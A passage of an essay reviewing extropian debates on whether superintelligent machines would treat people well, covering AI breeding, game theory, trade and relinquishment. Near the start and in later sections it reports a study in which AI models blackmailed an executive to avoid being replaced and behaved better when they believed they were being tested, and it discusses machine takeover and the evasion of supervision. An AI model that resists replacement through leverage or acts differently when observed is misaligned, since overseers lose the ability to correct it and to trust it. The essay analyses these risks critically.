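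*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had not been trained to behave harmfully. Each of 16 models from several companies acted as an assistant at a fictional firm, with access to its email. In one scenario, the model had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it with a system that had a different goal. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Several models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical, then blackmailed him anyway. Instructions not to do such things reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it.

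This looks like what internalism rules out, judging that something is wrong without having a sufficient motive to refrain. An internalist could reply that the models may have had some motive to refrain but a stronger one outweighed it, which weak internalism allows. An internalist could also reply that their remarks about ethics may not have been sincere judgements, only the kind of text that people write in such situations. The scenario was also contrived, and some models may have taken it for a test. When the researchers had Claude Opus 4 state whether it thought the situation was real, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the trials in which it said yes, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated.

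Neither experiment tests the claim Yudkowsky made in 1998. He expected convergence only in minds that far surpass ours and can examine and rewrite their own goals, and he predicted trouble before that point. The models in both studies were far less capable than that and could not change their own goals during the trials. A direct test would be to start several self-modifying systems with different values, let them improve themselves through many rounds, and see whether they ended up with the same values. Testing weak systems would provide little evidence about superintelligence, and people might not survive a bad result if the systems were superintelligent.

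## Would evolution and trade make machines cooperate with people?

Some extropians who did not believe in an objective morality still expected machines to treat people well. They argued that cooperating benefits those who do it, so evolution would favour machines that cooperate and markets would reward them. On this view, a machine would cooperate if it had an interest in continuing to deal with us, even if it did not know right from wrong.

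The extropians list discussed the idea in September and October 2000, in a thread called "Why would AI want to be friendly?". On 5 September, Yudkowsky quoted a subscriber named Zero Powers, who had asked the question. Zero Powers could see why people would want a friendly AI, but not why the AI would want to be friendly to them. In the AI's place, he would probably think people unworthy of his attention and feel that they were exploiting him. Yudkowsky replied that Zero Powers would feel this way because humans evolved to detect cheats, and that nobody could use such feelings to predict how a superintelligence would behave. Other subscribers wanted to use evolution to make AI friendly.

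### Breeding from the friendliest

J. R. Molloy proposed that evening to breed AIs for good behaviour. Once scientists had made one AI, they could copy it millions of times and let the copies compete to reproduce. "The friendliest AIs get to reproduce, the rest get terminated," he wrote. By the time the AIs surpassed human intelligence, many generations of culling would have made them far more trustworthy than any person. Molloy thought this would be much easier than bringing up children, since nobody is allowed to discard an unfriendly child. On 25 September he added that AI would go through many stages before reaching human level, and breeders could remove unfriendly prototypes along the way.

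Eugene Leitl (2000) thought an evolved AI was extremely unlikely to be friendly. In a message of 6 September, he called evolutionary algorithms by far the simplest way to get robust intelligence, and he expected nobody to write a superintelligence by hand. But he doubted that the culling would work, and briefly gave undecidability and containment as his reasons.

Undecidability is the computer science result that no general procedure can determine how every possible program will behave. A breeder who has watched an AI behave well in a thousand situations therefore can't be sure about the next one. Leitl's point about containment was that people will not keep a useful AI locked up, but will run many copies for a long time, until one reveals a hidden malignant tendency or mutates into something dangerous.

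The appeal to undecidability is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. Programmers can still prove a good deal about particular programs written with proof in mind. Leitl made a better point in another message that day, that the AIs people want are unpredictable, since otherwise a simple algorithm could do their work. A breeder who kept only the predictable ones would give up much of what makes AI valuable.

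Two recent experiments support his worry about hidden tendencies, though neither bred AIs over generations. The models that Betley and colleagues trained with a marker almost never misbehaved without it, so a breeder who didn't know about the marker would have kept them. In the blackmail study by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it stated that it was being evaluated, so culling by test results could favour systems that recognise tests.

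Leitl asked how anyone would supervise a billion AIs. Molloy answered that people should set aside a few million of them to watch the rest, as police, psychologists and executioners, and let only the above-average supervisors reproduce. But someone has to judge which supervisors are above average, and people can do this only while they understand what the AIs are doing. Leitl also thought it a serious mistake to let any centrally controlled power monitor a whole population.

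Molloy's plan also needs a definition of friendliness that breeders can measure. When another subscriber asked what "friendly" meant, Molloy said that everyone probably had their own idea of it. His own did not always include human survival. Leitl had warned that a prosperous community of superintelligences might drive all biological life extinct as a side effect of its business. Molloy replied on 8 September that this sounded a bit harsh but "would be worth it" if it guaranteed the emergence of something so wonderful. He joked often and may have been joking here. If he meant it, he was defending AI as a worthy successor to humanity and giving up the claim that it would be good for the humans alive now.

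### One system ahead of the rest

Breeding takes many generations, and Leitl doubted that people would have time for them. He asked what would happen if a seed AI needed only five minutes to reach godlike power and take over the world's networks. He compared this to the origin of life. Chemicals on the early Earth reacted for a long time until, by chance, a set of molecules formed that could copy itself, and it then consumed most of the others.

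Molloy had imagined millions of AIs as intelligent as dogs, all improving themselves at once while still guarding their owners' homes and investments. Leitl thought there was a negligible chance that a billion agents would all take off within the same minute. He imagined running a million times faster than other people, so that one of their days would give him almost three thousand years. A rival who started one minute later would then be nearly two years behind.

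Later in the month Molloy repeated that people could choose the friendliest AIs as parents of the next generation. Leitl replied that only the one AI that enters the loop of self-improvement matters, because it wipes out all the others, and he asked why that AI should remain friendly. Molloy's breeding plan didn't solve this problem, because it would make the average AI friendlier without controlling which one took off.

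The objection depends on a hard takeoff. In October Hal Finney argued that companies would put each improved AI to work immediately, because it would be worth money. The public would then know how far AI had advanced and would argue about the dangers long before any machine surpassed people. If he was right, breeders would have time to notice mistakes, though they would still need a way to find those an AI hid.

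Leitl and Yudkowsky both expected one system to win, but disagreed about what it would do next. Leitl thought it would "radiate", or split into many different kinds, as a species does when it reaches empty territory. Yudkowsky thought diversifying would not help a superintelligence to survive, be happy or be friendly, so it would happen only if the machine had an explicit drive to reproduce at its own expense. Damien Broderick, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted, replied that this assumed a superintelligence would never copy itself, or would copy itself without error for ever.

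Leitl made a similar point on 2 October, partly as an objection to the Sysop, Yudkowsky's proposed machine guardian. He argued that anything that copies itself imperfectly when resources are limited is subject to natural selection, whatever its goals. Two years earlier, in a message that Hanson quoted, Leitl had been unsure whether Darwin's theory would apply to superintelligences. Yudkowsky could answer that software can check its copies against the original, which living cells do much less well. But whether the winning machine remains a single entity or splits into diverging descendants, people would not be safe in either case. If it remains a single entity, their fate depends on its goals. If it splits, Leitl expected its descendants to fill every available niche, including ours, even if the original moved on to somewhere better.

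Leitl knew of no method that would keep AIs friendly. He suggested that nobody build AIs with evolutionary algorithms until uploading was mature, so that people could increase their own abilities first. A few days later, in a passage that Molloy quoted, he favoured temporary, enforceable regulation of AI at or above roughly human level. Many members of the list distrusted such proposals, but Leitl did not think competition would make the machines safe.

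### When cooperation pays

The optimists relied on a well-established idea about how selfish agents come to cooperate. Leitl accepted the idea but noted that it requires the agents to meet repeatedly, recognise those they have dealt with before, and measurably profit from the relationship. He thought a superintelligence would gain nothing measurable from humanity, just as we gain nothing from an ant colony three streets away.

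Game theorists study these conditions with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player receives the following points:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, you do better by defecting whatever the other player does. You get 5 instead of 3 if they cooperate, and 1 instead of 0 if they defect. The same is true for the other player, so both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

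Repetition can change this. Suppose that the game has no fixed end and that each player values a point in the next round at *d* times a point now. The number *d*, called the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for a patient player. Suppose also that each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. Steady cooperation is worth

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*).

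A player who defects gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both values by (1 − *d*) gives 3 for cooperating and 5 − 4*d* for defecting, so cooperating is at least as good when *d* is 0.5 or more. Players who don't care about each other can still cooperate, as long as both care enough about the future to fear retaliation.

Now suppose that one player can eliminate the other by defecting, and can then use the victim's resources to earn 4 points in every later round. Nobody remains to retaliate. Defection is now worth 5 + 4*d*/(1 − *d*), while cooperation is still worth 3/(1 − *d*). Defection is better at every discount factor because it earns more in every round. More patient players gain more by defecting, with a total advantage of 3 points when *d* is 0.5 and 11 points when *d* is 0.9.

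The result depends on what the survivor can earn alone. If it earned only 2 points a round, cooperation would pay whenever *d* was at least two thirds. If it can earn 3 or more, cooperation doesn't pay, however patient the player is. The threat of retaliation and the profit from cooperation are therefore separate protections, and a weak partner who cannot retaliate is safe only if it is worth more to the stronger one alive than its resources are.

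Jon Reeves, another subscriber, argued that killing or enslaving billions of people would take a lot of time and energy, and asked what motive a superintelligence could have. Yudkowsky answered that it might have no motive directed at people. It might see no particular difference between humans and other matter, and use us "for spare parts". The effort required to attack can still deter such a machine. In the game above, with *d* at 0.9, that effort would have to be equivalent to at least 11 points to make an attack not worthwhile, and a machine that grows more capable will probably need less effort to attack.

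Suppose also that an attack succeeds only with probability *p*, and that a failed attack brings permanent retaliation. Cooperation is then at least as good as attacking when the discount factor *d* is at least 2/(4 − 3*p*). If an attack has an even chance of success, *d* must be at least 0.8. If the chance is two thirds or higher, attacking is always better. These numbers come from an invented game and are not estimates of any real danger, but they show why the optimists' argument requires that no machine can be confident of winning.

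The threat of retaliation also deters less when a relationship is about to end. In the blackmail study, the model learned that the company was going to replace it, so it had little future cooperation to protect. The parallel is loose, since a language model may not weigh future rewards as a player in the theory does. But people who want to shut down or replace an AI will put it in the same position, and they need it to behave well even then.

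### Trade between unequal partners

Molloy and Michael Lorrey expected markets to give machines a reason to be helpful. Molloy wrote that superintelligences that developed in a free market would first have to make some money and curry favour with the right people "and more importantly with the right SIs". Lorrey expected a superintelligence to understand that it owed its existence to its makers and still needed their help. He thought it would learn how markets work and solve people's problems in exchange for more processing power and autonomy.

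Yudkowsky called this "seriously over-anthropomorphic". Lorrey had assumed that the machine would want independence, without explaining where that desire would come from. Lorrey replied that programmers would probably copy much of the human mind, because they know it works, and that an AI whose only information came from human civilisation would at first resemble humans. It would be curious and eventually want to leave the "jar" in which people had developed it. In the meantime, people could keep it on an isolated network and use a kill switch, which requires little intelligence to operate.

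Lorrey was right that AI might learn from human civilisation, since language models learn from human writing. But we can infer little from this about whether they will be good trading partners, because people have written about fraud and conquest as well as honest business. Under his bargain, a machine would work in exchange for autonomy, so it would lose that reason to work once it became autonomous.

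Extropians still discuss what an AI would want. Keith Henson (2025) forwarded *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, a newsletter by Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, to a later extropian list. Drexler writes in the introduction that every intelligence we have known came from biological evolution, and that this has shaped our intuitions about intelligence. Henson said he had given the AI in his story *The Clinic Seed* a few human motives, mainly a wish for the good opinion of humans and other AIs, and asked how this could go wrong. A machine with that motive would have a reason to curry favour, as Molloy hoped, but Henson had to write the motive into it.

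Suppose, though, that a machine does want things people can make. Economists have a strong argument that it could gain by trading with them even if it is better at everything. The principle is called comparative advantage. J. Storrs Hall, in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI* (2007), illustrates it with two workers making two products:

| | Widgets per hour | Doohickeys per hour |
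|---|---|---|
| **You** | 8 | 4 |
| **Joe** | 1 | 1 |

Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while Joe can make only one of either. Making a doohickey takes you as long as making two widgets, but it takes Joe only as long as making one widget. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes 8 doohickeys. You give him 12 widgets for all 8 doohickeys, which leaves you with 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys. Making those alone would have taken you eight and a half hours, so you save half an hour. Joe would have needed twelve hours to make his 12 widgets, so he saves four. Hall concludes that both sides will benefit from trade even if AIs become much more productive than people.

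The example compares trading with working alone but leaves out taking Joe's workshop. Trading saves you half an hour, which is worth 4 widgets a day to you. Suppose you could copy yourself, as Hall expects AIs to do, and your copy could make 64 widgets a day with Joe's tools and materials. If you would lose less than 60 of those widgets a day by taking and holding the workshop, you would gain more by robbing Joe than by trading with him. Human thieves can't copy themselves, so they seldom have this option.

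The gain from trade also becomes less important as the gap widens. If you worked a thousand times faster, the exchange with Joe would still gain you 4 widgets, but you would be making 64,000 a day. The trade would save you 1.8 seconds, so you would do better to ignore Joe if agreeing terms with him took longer than that. Comparative advantage also doesn't ensure that Joe earns enough to live on. You would never give him more than 16 widgets for his day's work, since you could make 8 doohickeys yourself in the time it takes you to make 16 widgets, and he might need 20 to survive.

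Hall had another reason to think robbery is a poor strategy. He cited World Bank figures from 2006 that divide the wealth of nations into natural resources, produced capital such as roads and factories, and intangible capital such as skills and institutions. Natural resources made up 26% of wealth per person in low-income countries and only 2% in high-income ones, where intangible capital made up about 80%. An invader cannot carry off a population's education or its trust in the courts. But a machine that could do all the work itself might have no use for our skills and still want our land, energy and materials.

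### Law, property and a world of many machines

The optimists' best reply is that strong people could often profit by robbing weak ones too, but the law usually stops them. A machine that seized Joe's workshop might face courts, police and other machines as capable as itself. This reply holds only if there are many machines of roughly equal power, and Robin Hanson gave reasons to expect AI to develop gradually enough to produce them.

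Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea in 1998, and 13 did. After Vinge responded, the commenters and anyone else who wanted to join debated the idea on the extropians list for two weeks in September. Hanson published a selection of 15 messages by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

Vinge expected progress to speed up once minds ran on faster hardware. Hanson objected that economic growth had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much increase in growth. He thought that even if total computing power did drive the economy, output might double about every two years, or grow by roughly 41% a year. That is much faster than the world economy has ever grown, though still far slower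 than Leitl's five-minute takeoff.

Hanson also examined a passage in which Yudkowsky imagined computers designing faster computers, with each doubling of speed taking half as long as the one before. He argued that if more thinking shortened the doubling time, population growth should already have shortened it. Humanity had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in how quickly computers improved. He didn't expect doubling the number of researchers the next year to halve the doubling time either.

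Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage to illustrate feedback, not to make a technical argument. Researchers had always worked with the same human brains, whereas an AI could improve the intelligence that does the research. With computing power equal to a human brain's and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could produce an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years. He expected the Singularity between an hour and a year after that. Hanson's historical data can't rule out his forecast, because no past economy could redesign its workers' minds. But Yudkowsky's confidence rested mostly on what he believed he could build. He and Hanson resumed the debate in 2008.

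Another participant, Damien Sullivan, applied the economic view to superintelligence. He argued that companies are already superhuman in some respects, since no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. He wrote that people in rich Western countries are much like people elsewhere, but literacy, reliable contracts, secure property and working prices let them organise on a much larger scale. In that sense, he argued, the Singularity had already happened or was still going on. Hanson thought this "the right way to think about things". In his view, the market value of new creatures depends on the labour they offer, and the smarter ones are those whose work commands higher pay.

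J. Maxwell Legg replied on 14 September, in a message that quotes Hanson, that some people say smarter creatures lie, cheat and extort more often. This is a problem for Hanson's measure because high earnings may come from valuable work or from power over others, and income alone does not show which.

*AI/SI economics* (LaTorra, 2001) quotes a January 2001 message in which Anders Sandberg again made the case for economics. He complained that people who discussed superintelligence often assumed it would take what it needed by superior force. They tended to imagine one machine advancing far beyond everything else, and they ignored the economy it would appear in and the other agents it would develop alongside. Michael LaTorra agreed that several superintelligences would almost certainly develop some system of exchange, but added that it might take the form of a market or of conflict.

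Frank Sudia, who worked on legal and technical standards for digital signatures, offers a legal version of the argument in *A Jurisprudence of Artilects*. He argues that because artilects (artificial intellects) have no bodies, they will depend heavily on our legal and political system to secure their rights, and so are likely to become model citizens. This seems reasonable for a machine that owns its money and computers only because courts recognise its ownership, but less so for one that can defend its own property. According to an essay on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, which also published Hall's chapter, AIs will weigh the rewards and penalties of betrayal as people do, and justice often favours the more intelligent and richer party.

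A world of many machines would make an attack riskier. If a dozen machines of similar power would punish any machine that seized property, the chance of a successful robbery might fall so low that cooperation would be the better choice. Each machine would have a selfish reason to enforce the law, since the law would also protect its own property.

It is less clear that they would enforce it on behalf of people. Leitl asked Molloy whether a stable and prosperous community of superintelligences would mean the same for humans. A defender of Hanson's view could answer that AI designs become obsolete quickly. The strongest machine today may be weak in ten years, so it has reason to support a rule that protects the weak, whoever they are. This is a good argument for a general rule, but the machines could also adopt a narrower one that protects only machines. Human societies have often upheld property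 rights among their own citizens while taking land from outsiders.

AI companies compete today, yet models from different companies resorted to blackmail in the study by Lynch and colleagues. Each model acted alone, so the study did not test whether AIs would restrain one another. It does suggest that having many makers will not, by itself, produce AIs that people would want to police other AIs.

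### How far a conscience would develop unaided

Hall was more cautious than his title, which suggests that virtuous machines would appear by themselves. He thought people would almost certainly build AIs without a conscience, probably within two decades, and he called such machines superhuman psychopaths. He used "conscience" to mean both built-in moral equipment and an ethic learned from a culture. He expected companies to make their AIs aggressive and selfish, and armies to reject weapons that questioned orders on moral grounds.

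Hall thought a conscience could evolve under certain conditions. His evidence was human evolution and a series of tournaments in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had computer programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat, which cooperated at first and then copied the other player's last move, did well by cooperating with other "nice" programs. Hall inferred that cooperators can prosper wherever independent agents recognise one another. He thought that if AIs lived in the same environment as our ancestors, they would eventually evolve a similar morality, and that if people gave them one at the start, it should be stable.

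But Hall added that the AIs' environment would differ from ours. AIs might vary in ability much more than people do, and one with an early lead might acquire resources faster than the others. That could remove the evolutionary pressure to return favours. Hall recognised this as the main weakness of the argument from evolution, but thought it manageable because he did not expect a hard takeoff. He predicted that a full decade would probably pass between the first general AIs able to improve themselves and AIs significantly more capable than people, and that no one person or group would control what happened in that time.

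He reasoned partly that early human-level AIs would work as secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. Language models have since become good at programming, which weakens this argument. His other reasons, such as the years of experience developers need with any new kind of system, are unaffected.

Hall gave several reasons to hope that AIs would be better than us. They would not die of old age, so they could expect to live with the consequences of their actions. They could keep detailed records of how others had behaved, and might open their code to inspection to prove that they would keep a promise. They could also lack the human readiness to obey authority against one's own moral sense. He pointed out that criminals tend to have lower than average IQs, and argued that smarter agents are more likely to see that honesty benefits them in the long run. Most of these are reasons why honesty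 would benefit a machine among its equals. The evidence on crime comes from humans who live under laws and can be caught by other humans, so we cannot infer from it how an agent behaves when nobody can punish it.

He also asked which good qualities would survive as a machine rewrote itself. He proposed starting with traits that a self-improving AI would have no reason to discard, which he called invariants. He named intelligence, a knowledge of economics and game theory, the ability to reliably guarantee its conduct to others, and enlightened self-interest. He counted self-interest as an advantage because a community can reward and punish an agent that has it.

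Hall was probably right that a machine would keep these traits, since they would help it with almost any goal. But game theory covers situations where one player can eliminate the other as well as those where both must keep dealing with each other, and a machine that understood game theory would know which situation it was in.

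## Would people become the superintelligence, or be succeeded by it?

Trade and deterrence matter only if people and superintelligences are separate parties. Max More hoped that people would enhance themselves until they became the superintelligence. Hans Moravec expected machines to replace people, but he regarded the machines as humanity's children and thought it right for them to inherit the future.

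### More and Kurzweil on merging with machines

In July 1999 a subscriber called den Otter argued on the extropians list that a superintelligence would not bother to help humans, just as people do not respect ants. He expected it to see no reason to tolerate competitors and to try to control everything around it. He wanted to be among the first to upload because he thought the alternative was to "meekly wait and hope" for mercy from whoever became superintelligent first.

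More replied on 28 July that den Otter was assuming one side can gain only what the other loses. By the same reasoning, he wrote, adults should keep children ignorant, because educated children will compete with them. He would welcome a prosperous Africa for the ideas and goods it would add to the world, and he thought a superintelligence could welcome uploaded humans in the same way. He considered omnipotence a fantasy and did not think total control desirable, even if he held it.

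But More agreed with den Otter that some uploads or superintelligences might well want to wipe people out, and that it made sense to deal with them from a position of strength. He favoured augmenting human intelligence over building independent superintelligences, though he was unsure how much anyone could influence which went faster. He thought Moravec, and perhaps Yudkowsky, wanted something better to replace people. More did not want to be replaced, and wrote, "I want to *become* something better."

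If More becomes the superintelligence, he needs to know that it will still be him, rather than have a guarantee that it will be kind to him. In a later essay, *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More explains that most transhumanists are functionalists. They believe that something is a belief or a desire because of its role in the mind, whatever material it is made of. If someone gradually replaced your neurons with synthetic parts that played the same role, the same mind might persist. This supports uploading better than it supports enhancement, because enhancement is meant to change how the mind works. Functionalism alone does not settle how far a mind can change before the original person is gone.

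The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known version of the idea. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected people to add computer technology to themselves gradually until they were superhumanly intelligent. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he made this merger a core feature of the Singularity and predicted that most "human" intelligence would become non-biological. He defined the Singularity as an expansion of human intelligence "by a factor of trillions", as quoted by Daniel Smith on a *Times of Israel* blog. He still held this view in the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. *Human Life Review* quotes his forecast that people will extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud.

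If a mind grows by a factor of a trillion, the original brain supplies about one trillionth of the result. The other parts, which somebody has to design, will largely determine whether the merged mind still wants what the person wanted.

Kurzweil did not think merging would remove the danger from hostile AI. He wrote in 2005 that no purely technical strategy would work against it, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who quotes this in his *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, objected that designers could make the greater intelligence not want to get around those measures. Kurzweil's argument is also a problem for his own plan, since it implies that a brain could not restrain a far more intelligent extension of itself. The extension, like a separate machine, would have to be designed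 not to want to escape control.

### Moravec's mind children

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec pointed out that people already depend on a vast store of information outside their genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Robots that could think and act like people could carry on human culture, and build and improve themselves, without us or our genes. Human DNA would then be "out of a job", having lost an evolutionary race to a new kind of competitor.

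Moravec (1993), in *The Age of Robots*, based his forecast on computing power. He compared the circuits of the human retina with computer vision programs and estimated that matching the retina takes a billion calculations a second, about what an average supercomputer could then do. A whole brain would need ten thousand times as many, or ten trillion. Machine calculation had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate a supercomputer would match the brain in about 27 years. Moravec allowed longer for that much power to become cheap enough to put inside a robot. He expected robots with the brainpower of reptiles from 2000 to 2010, of mammals in the 2010s, of primates in the 2020s and of humans in the 2030s.

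In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of his next book, *Robot* (1999), Moravec considered the development of intelligent robots inevitable, barring cataclysms, because every step would benefit the people who made or used them. He wrote that the robots would take over essential jobs and could "rather quickly" displace humans from existence. This alarmed him less than it did many people because he saw the machines as "ourselves in more potent form". He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

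Moravec did not expect the machines to exterminate anyone. He thought people could create "tame" superintelligences that would protect and support them for a while, just as grown children sometimes look after elderly parents. To pay for this, he proposed taxing companies to pension off workers who lost their jobs to automation, starting with the oldest, in an undated conversation, *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec by Dike Blair*. The retirement age would then fall in stages until it reached birth. Elon University records that he made much the same proposal in *Wired* in 1995.

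*The Futurist* (1999) reported that Moravec foresaw unprecedented wealth, health and pleasure for humans, but thought they might live like pets or animals in a nature preserve. According to the publicity for *Robot* (1999), many of our descendants will instead upload themselves into computers and become "ex humans".

The pension plan requires people to keep taxing companies run entirely by machines more intelligent than them. Moravec admitted that keeping superintelligences tame would take advance planning and "diligent maintenance", and he did not expect it to last. He thought the future belonged to "wild" intelligences beyond human constraints, which would spread through space and turn ordinary matter into thinking matter.

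Suppose people live comfortably on robot-funded pensions, have fewer and fewer children, and eventually die out, while machines descended from our inventions fill the galaxy. Moravec could call those machines benign because they looked after people before surpassing them, but Max More could not, because everyone who had hoped to go on living and improving would be dead. Moravec tended to play down the difference between being succeeded and being transformed, though it matters a great deal to the people concerned whether they survive. In 1993 he wrote that humanity would have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something new, "depending on your point of view".

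The comparison with children is also weaker than it looks. Children are born with a capacity for affection, and their parents don't normally have to die out to make room for them. According to the publicity for *Robot*, the machines will share our goals and values. That would be a real inheritance, and without it they would be our children only in the sense that we built them. But Moravec expected the wild machines to escape human constraints, and he gave no reason in the synopsis why they should keep human values.

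### Who gets there first, and who is left behind

More's hope fails if somebody builds an independent superintelligence before people have enhanced themselves very much. In 1993, Moravec gave a reason to expect this. He thought imitating nervous systems directly was a very slow route to AI because examining a working brain in detail is so tedious, though he added that new instruments might change that. Uploading requires examining a person's whole brain in that detail, whereas AI developers don't have to copy anyone's brain. So far, events have followed the order More feared. AI systems have improved enormously since 1999, but nobody has uploaded a human being.

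Enhancing people in small steps, so that they absorb each advance in computing as it comes, would not necessarily avoid the race. If computers improve a thousandfold in twenty years, their power doubles about every two years, while the brain attached to them stays as it is. Requiring the brain to approve every important decision will make the combination slower than a rival machine with no human part, but without that requirement it is hard to say that the person is still in charge.

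An enhanced human might also be dangerous. By den Otter's own argument, the first person to upload would have good reason to stop everyone else from following, and he hoped to be one of the first. A human candidate has an advantage over a machine because people start with some sympathy for one another and others can judge the candidate's character beforehand. But den Otter expected a superintelligence to modify its emotions at will and to discard altruism as a handicap. In 2000, Max More thought that people should use this ability to "debug human nature", and that refining their own psychology could protect them from the corrupting effects of power. However, anyone who can remove their anger can also remove their compassion, and a person already corrupted by power would be the one choosing what to remove.

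Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew several extropians, worried more about the people who would not be enhanced. He was disturbed by the 1993 interview in which Moravec compared humans to a discarded rocket stage. Moravec had also called the social and economic effects of robots "largely irrelevant". When the interviewer, Mark Dery, said he would not compare failed reptile species with people at the bottom of society, Moravec answered, "But I would." Goertzel granted that Moravec was playing devil's advocate.

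Goertzel's broader complaint was that extropians wrote very little about how the benefits of technology would reach people who could not afford it. They seemed to assume that wealth would trickle down. He found this plausible but wrong, and their lack of interest in the details made him wonder whether they took it seriously themselves. His friend Sasha Chislenko, an extropian programmer, once told him, only half joking, that air should have a price and that those who couldn't pay should suffocate. Goertzel wrote that Chislenko was unfailingly kind in person, but he worried that later readers might adopt the philosophy without the kindness. He imagined "cyborg despots" citing extropian writings to argue that it hardly mattered whether they killed off obsolete humans.

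Some years earlier, he had suggested on the list that compassion is an ethical universal and that complex societies could not have evolved without it. He got a few hostile replies, and then the subscribers went back to their previous subjects.

Goertzel's essay is unfair to More in places. Goertzel wrote that extropians eventually wanted to get rid of humanity, but More had told the list a year earlier that he did not want anything to supersede him. More was describing what he wanted for himself, though, and did not say how many other people could expect the same or what would protect those who were unable or unwilling to change.

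### Bill Joy and relinquishment

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. In *Our Technological Future*, Dixon (2000) summarised Joy's warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. According to More, Joy first became alarmed when he overheard a conversation between Kurzweil and Moravec. Joy called on the world to relinquish the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

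M. E. Smith, a subscriber to the extropians list, predicted that many members would disagree with Joy's view that the end of humanity "can and should be prevented". Someone replied that the end of humanity could mean the end of "humanity as we know it", which might include people turning themselves into something else. Ken Clements, who had read Joy's article, expected it to be "a watershed event".

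More's reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), appeared on the Extropy Institute's website on 7 May. He argued that relinquishment would not work and was unethical.

More wrote that relinquishment would not work because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promise wealth, health and military power. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. If only responsible people held back, they would leave the most powerful tools to the hateful and the authoritarian. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster, so that they could defend themselves. He accepted narrower precautions, such as Eric Drexler's proposal to design nanomachines that stop working without a rare ingredient.

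This argument works best for weapons that one side can use against another, because knowing how an engineered disease works may help in treating it. It is weaker for what More called "runaway" AI, which by definition its makers do not control. A careful country that builds such a machine first is no safer unless it has also learned how to control it. More called for further thought about limiting runaway AI and for preventive measures, but he proposed none. He suggested that the danger had received less attention because AI seemed to get further away with every step forward.

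His main answer was to "embrace and extend", a phrase he took from business strategy. The faster people absorbed advances in computing into their bodies and organisations, he argued, the smaller the risk, because the machines would "become part of us". He preferred Kurzweil's future to Moravec's, which he called an "apartheid of human and machine".

More's ethical argument began with a comparison to Pascal's wager. Relinquishment would be the rational choice if it greatly reduced the chance of extinction and did little harm. More denied both conditions because he thought global relinquishment had practically no chance of succeeding and would allow deaths that new medicine could prevent. He wrote that ageing and death were already a "serial extinction" of humanity.

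Some invented numbers show how much the case for relinquishment depends on the harm it would do. Suppose it would reduce the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points if everyone complied, and there is 1 chance in 100 that everyone would. The expected reduction is then 0.1 points, or six million lives out of six billion, which is a large benefit even though the policy would almost certainly fail. But about six million people died every six weeks in 2000, so delaying medical advances could cancel out that benefit even if the delay caused only a small fraction of each year's deaths. The calculation also counts only people already alive, and anyone who cares about future generations as well will give extinction much more weight.

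More based his case on values as well as such calculations. He wrote that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved humanity's odds of survival, because survival alone was not enough for him. He also valued the search for knowledge and the drive to go beyond human limits. Someone may accept a greater risk to their own life for these things, but More was recommending a policy that would expose everyone to that risk.

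The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* gives another objection, from the MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos. He argued that we cannot decide in advance which technologies to give up, because we cannot even say whether cars have been good or bad for society. If he was right, the same ignorance also undermines any assurance that a technology will be safe.

### The Proactionary Principle

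More developed his answer to Joy into a general rule for decisions about technology. He published a first version, *The Proactionary Principle*, in 2004, after the Extropy Institute held an online conference on the precautionary principle. One well-known version of that principle tells people to take precautions against an activity that threatens health or the environment, even before science has fully established cause and effect. It also requires those who want to carry out the activity to prove that it is safe. More instead placed the burden of proof on those who want restrictions.

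More (2005) posted an "almost final" version that November, with ten component principles. It asks decision-makers to count the opportunities lost by giving up a technology as fully as the harm it may do, to consider the risks of the alternatives, and to judge natural and technological dangers by the same standard. Disinterested experts should make the forecasts using explicit methods, someone should be appointed to argue the other side, and everyone affected should have a say. A restriction is worth considering only if the harm is both significantly probable and severe, and it should be no stricter than the harm warrants.

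Econlib (2007), an economics website, praised More's appreciation of opportunity cost, the value of what you give up by choosing something else. The writer noted that we can look back to the year 1000 and see how lucky we are that people allowed drastic change. This is a good reason to count lost progress as a harm, but it is biased as evidence about extinction, because people can only look back on dangers that humanity has survived.

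More also gave rules for deciding which dangers to deal with first. The table applies them to the danger that a future superintelligence might kill everyone, as that danger would have looked in 2005.

| Rule | Effect on the priority of this danger |
|---|---|
| Risks to human and other intelligent life come before risks to other species. | Raises it |
| Non-lethal threats to human health come before threats only to the environment. | None |
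| Immediate threats come before distant ones. | Lowers it |
| Known and proven threats come before hypothetical ones. | Lowers it |
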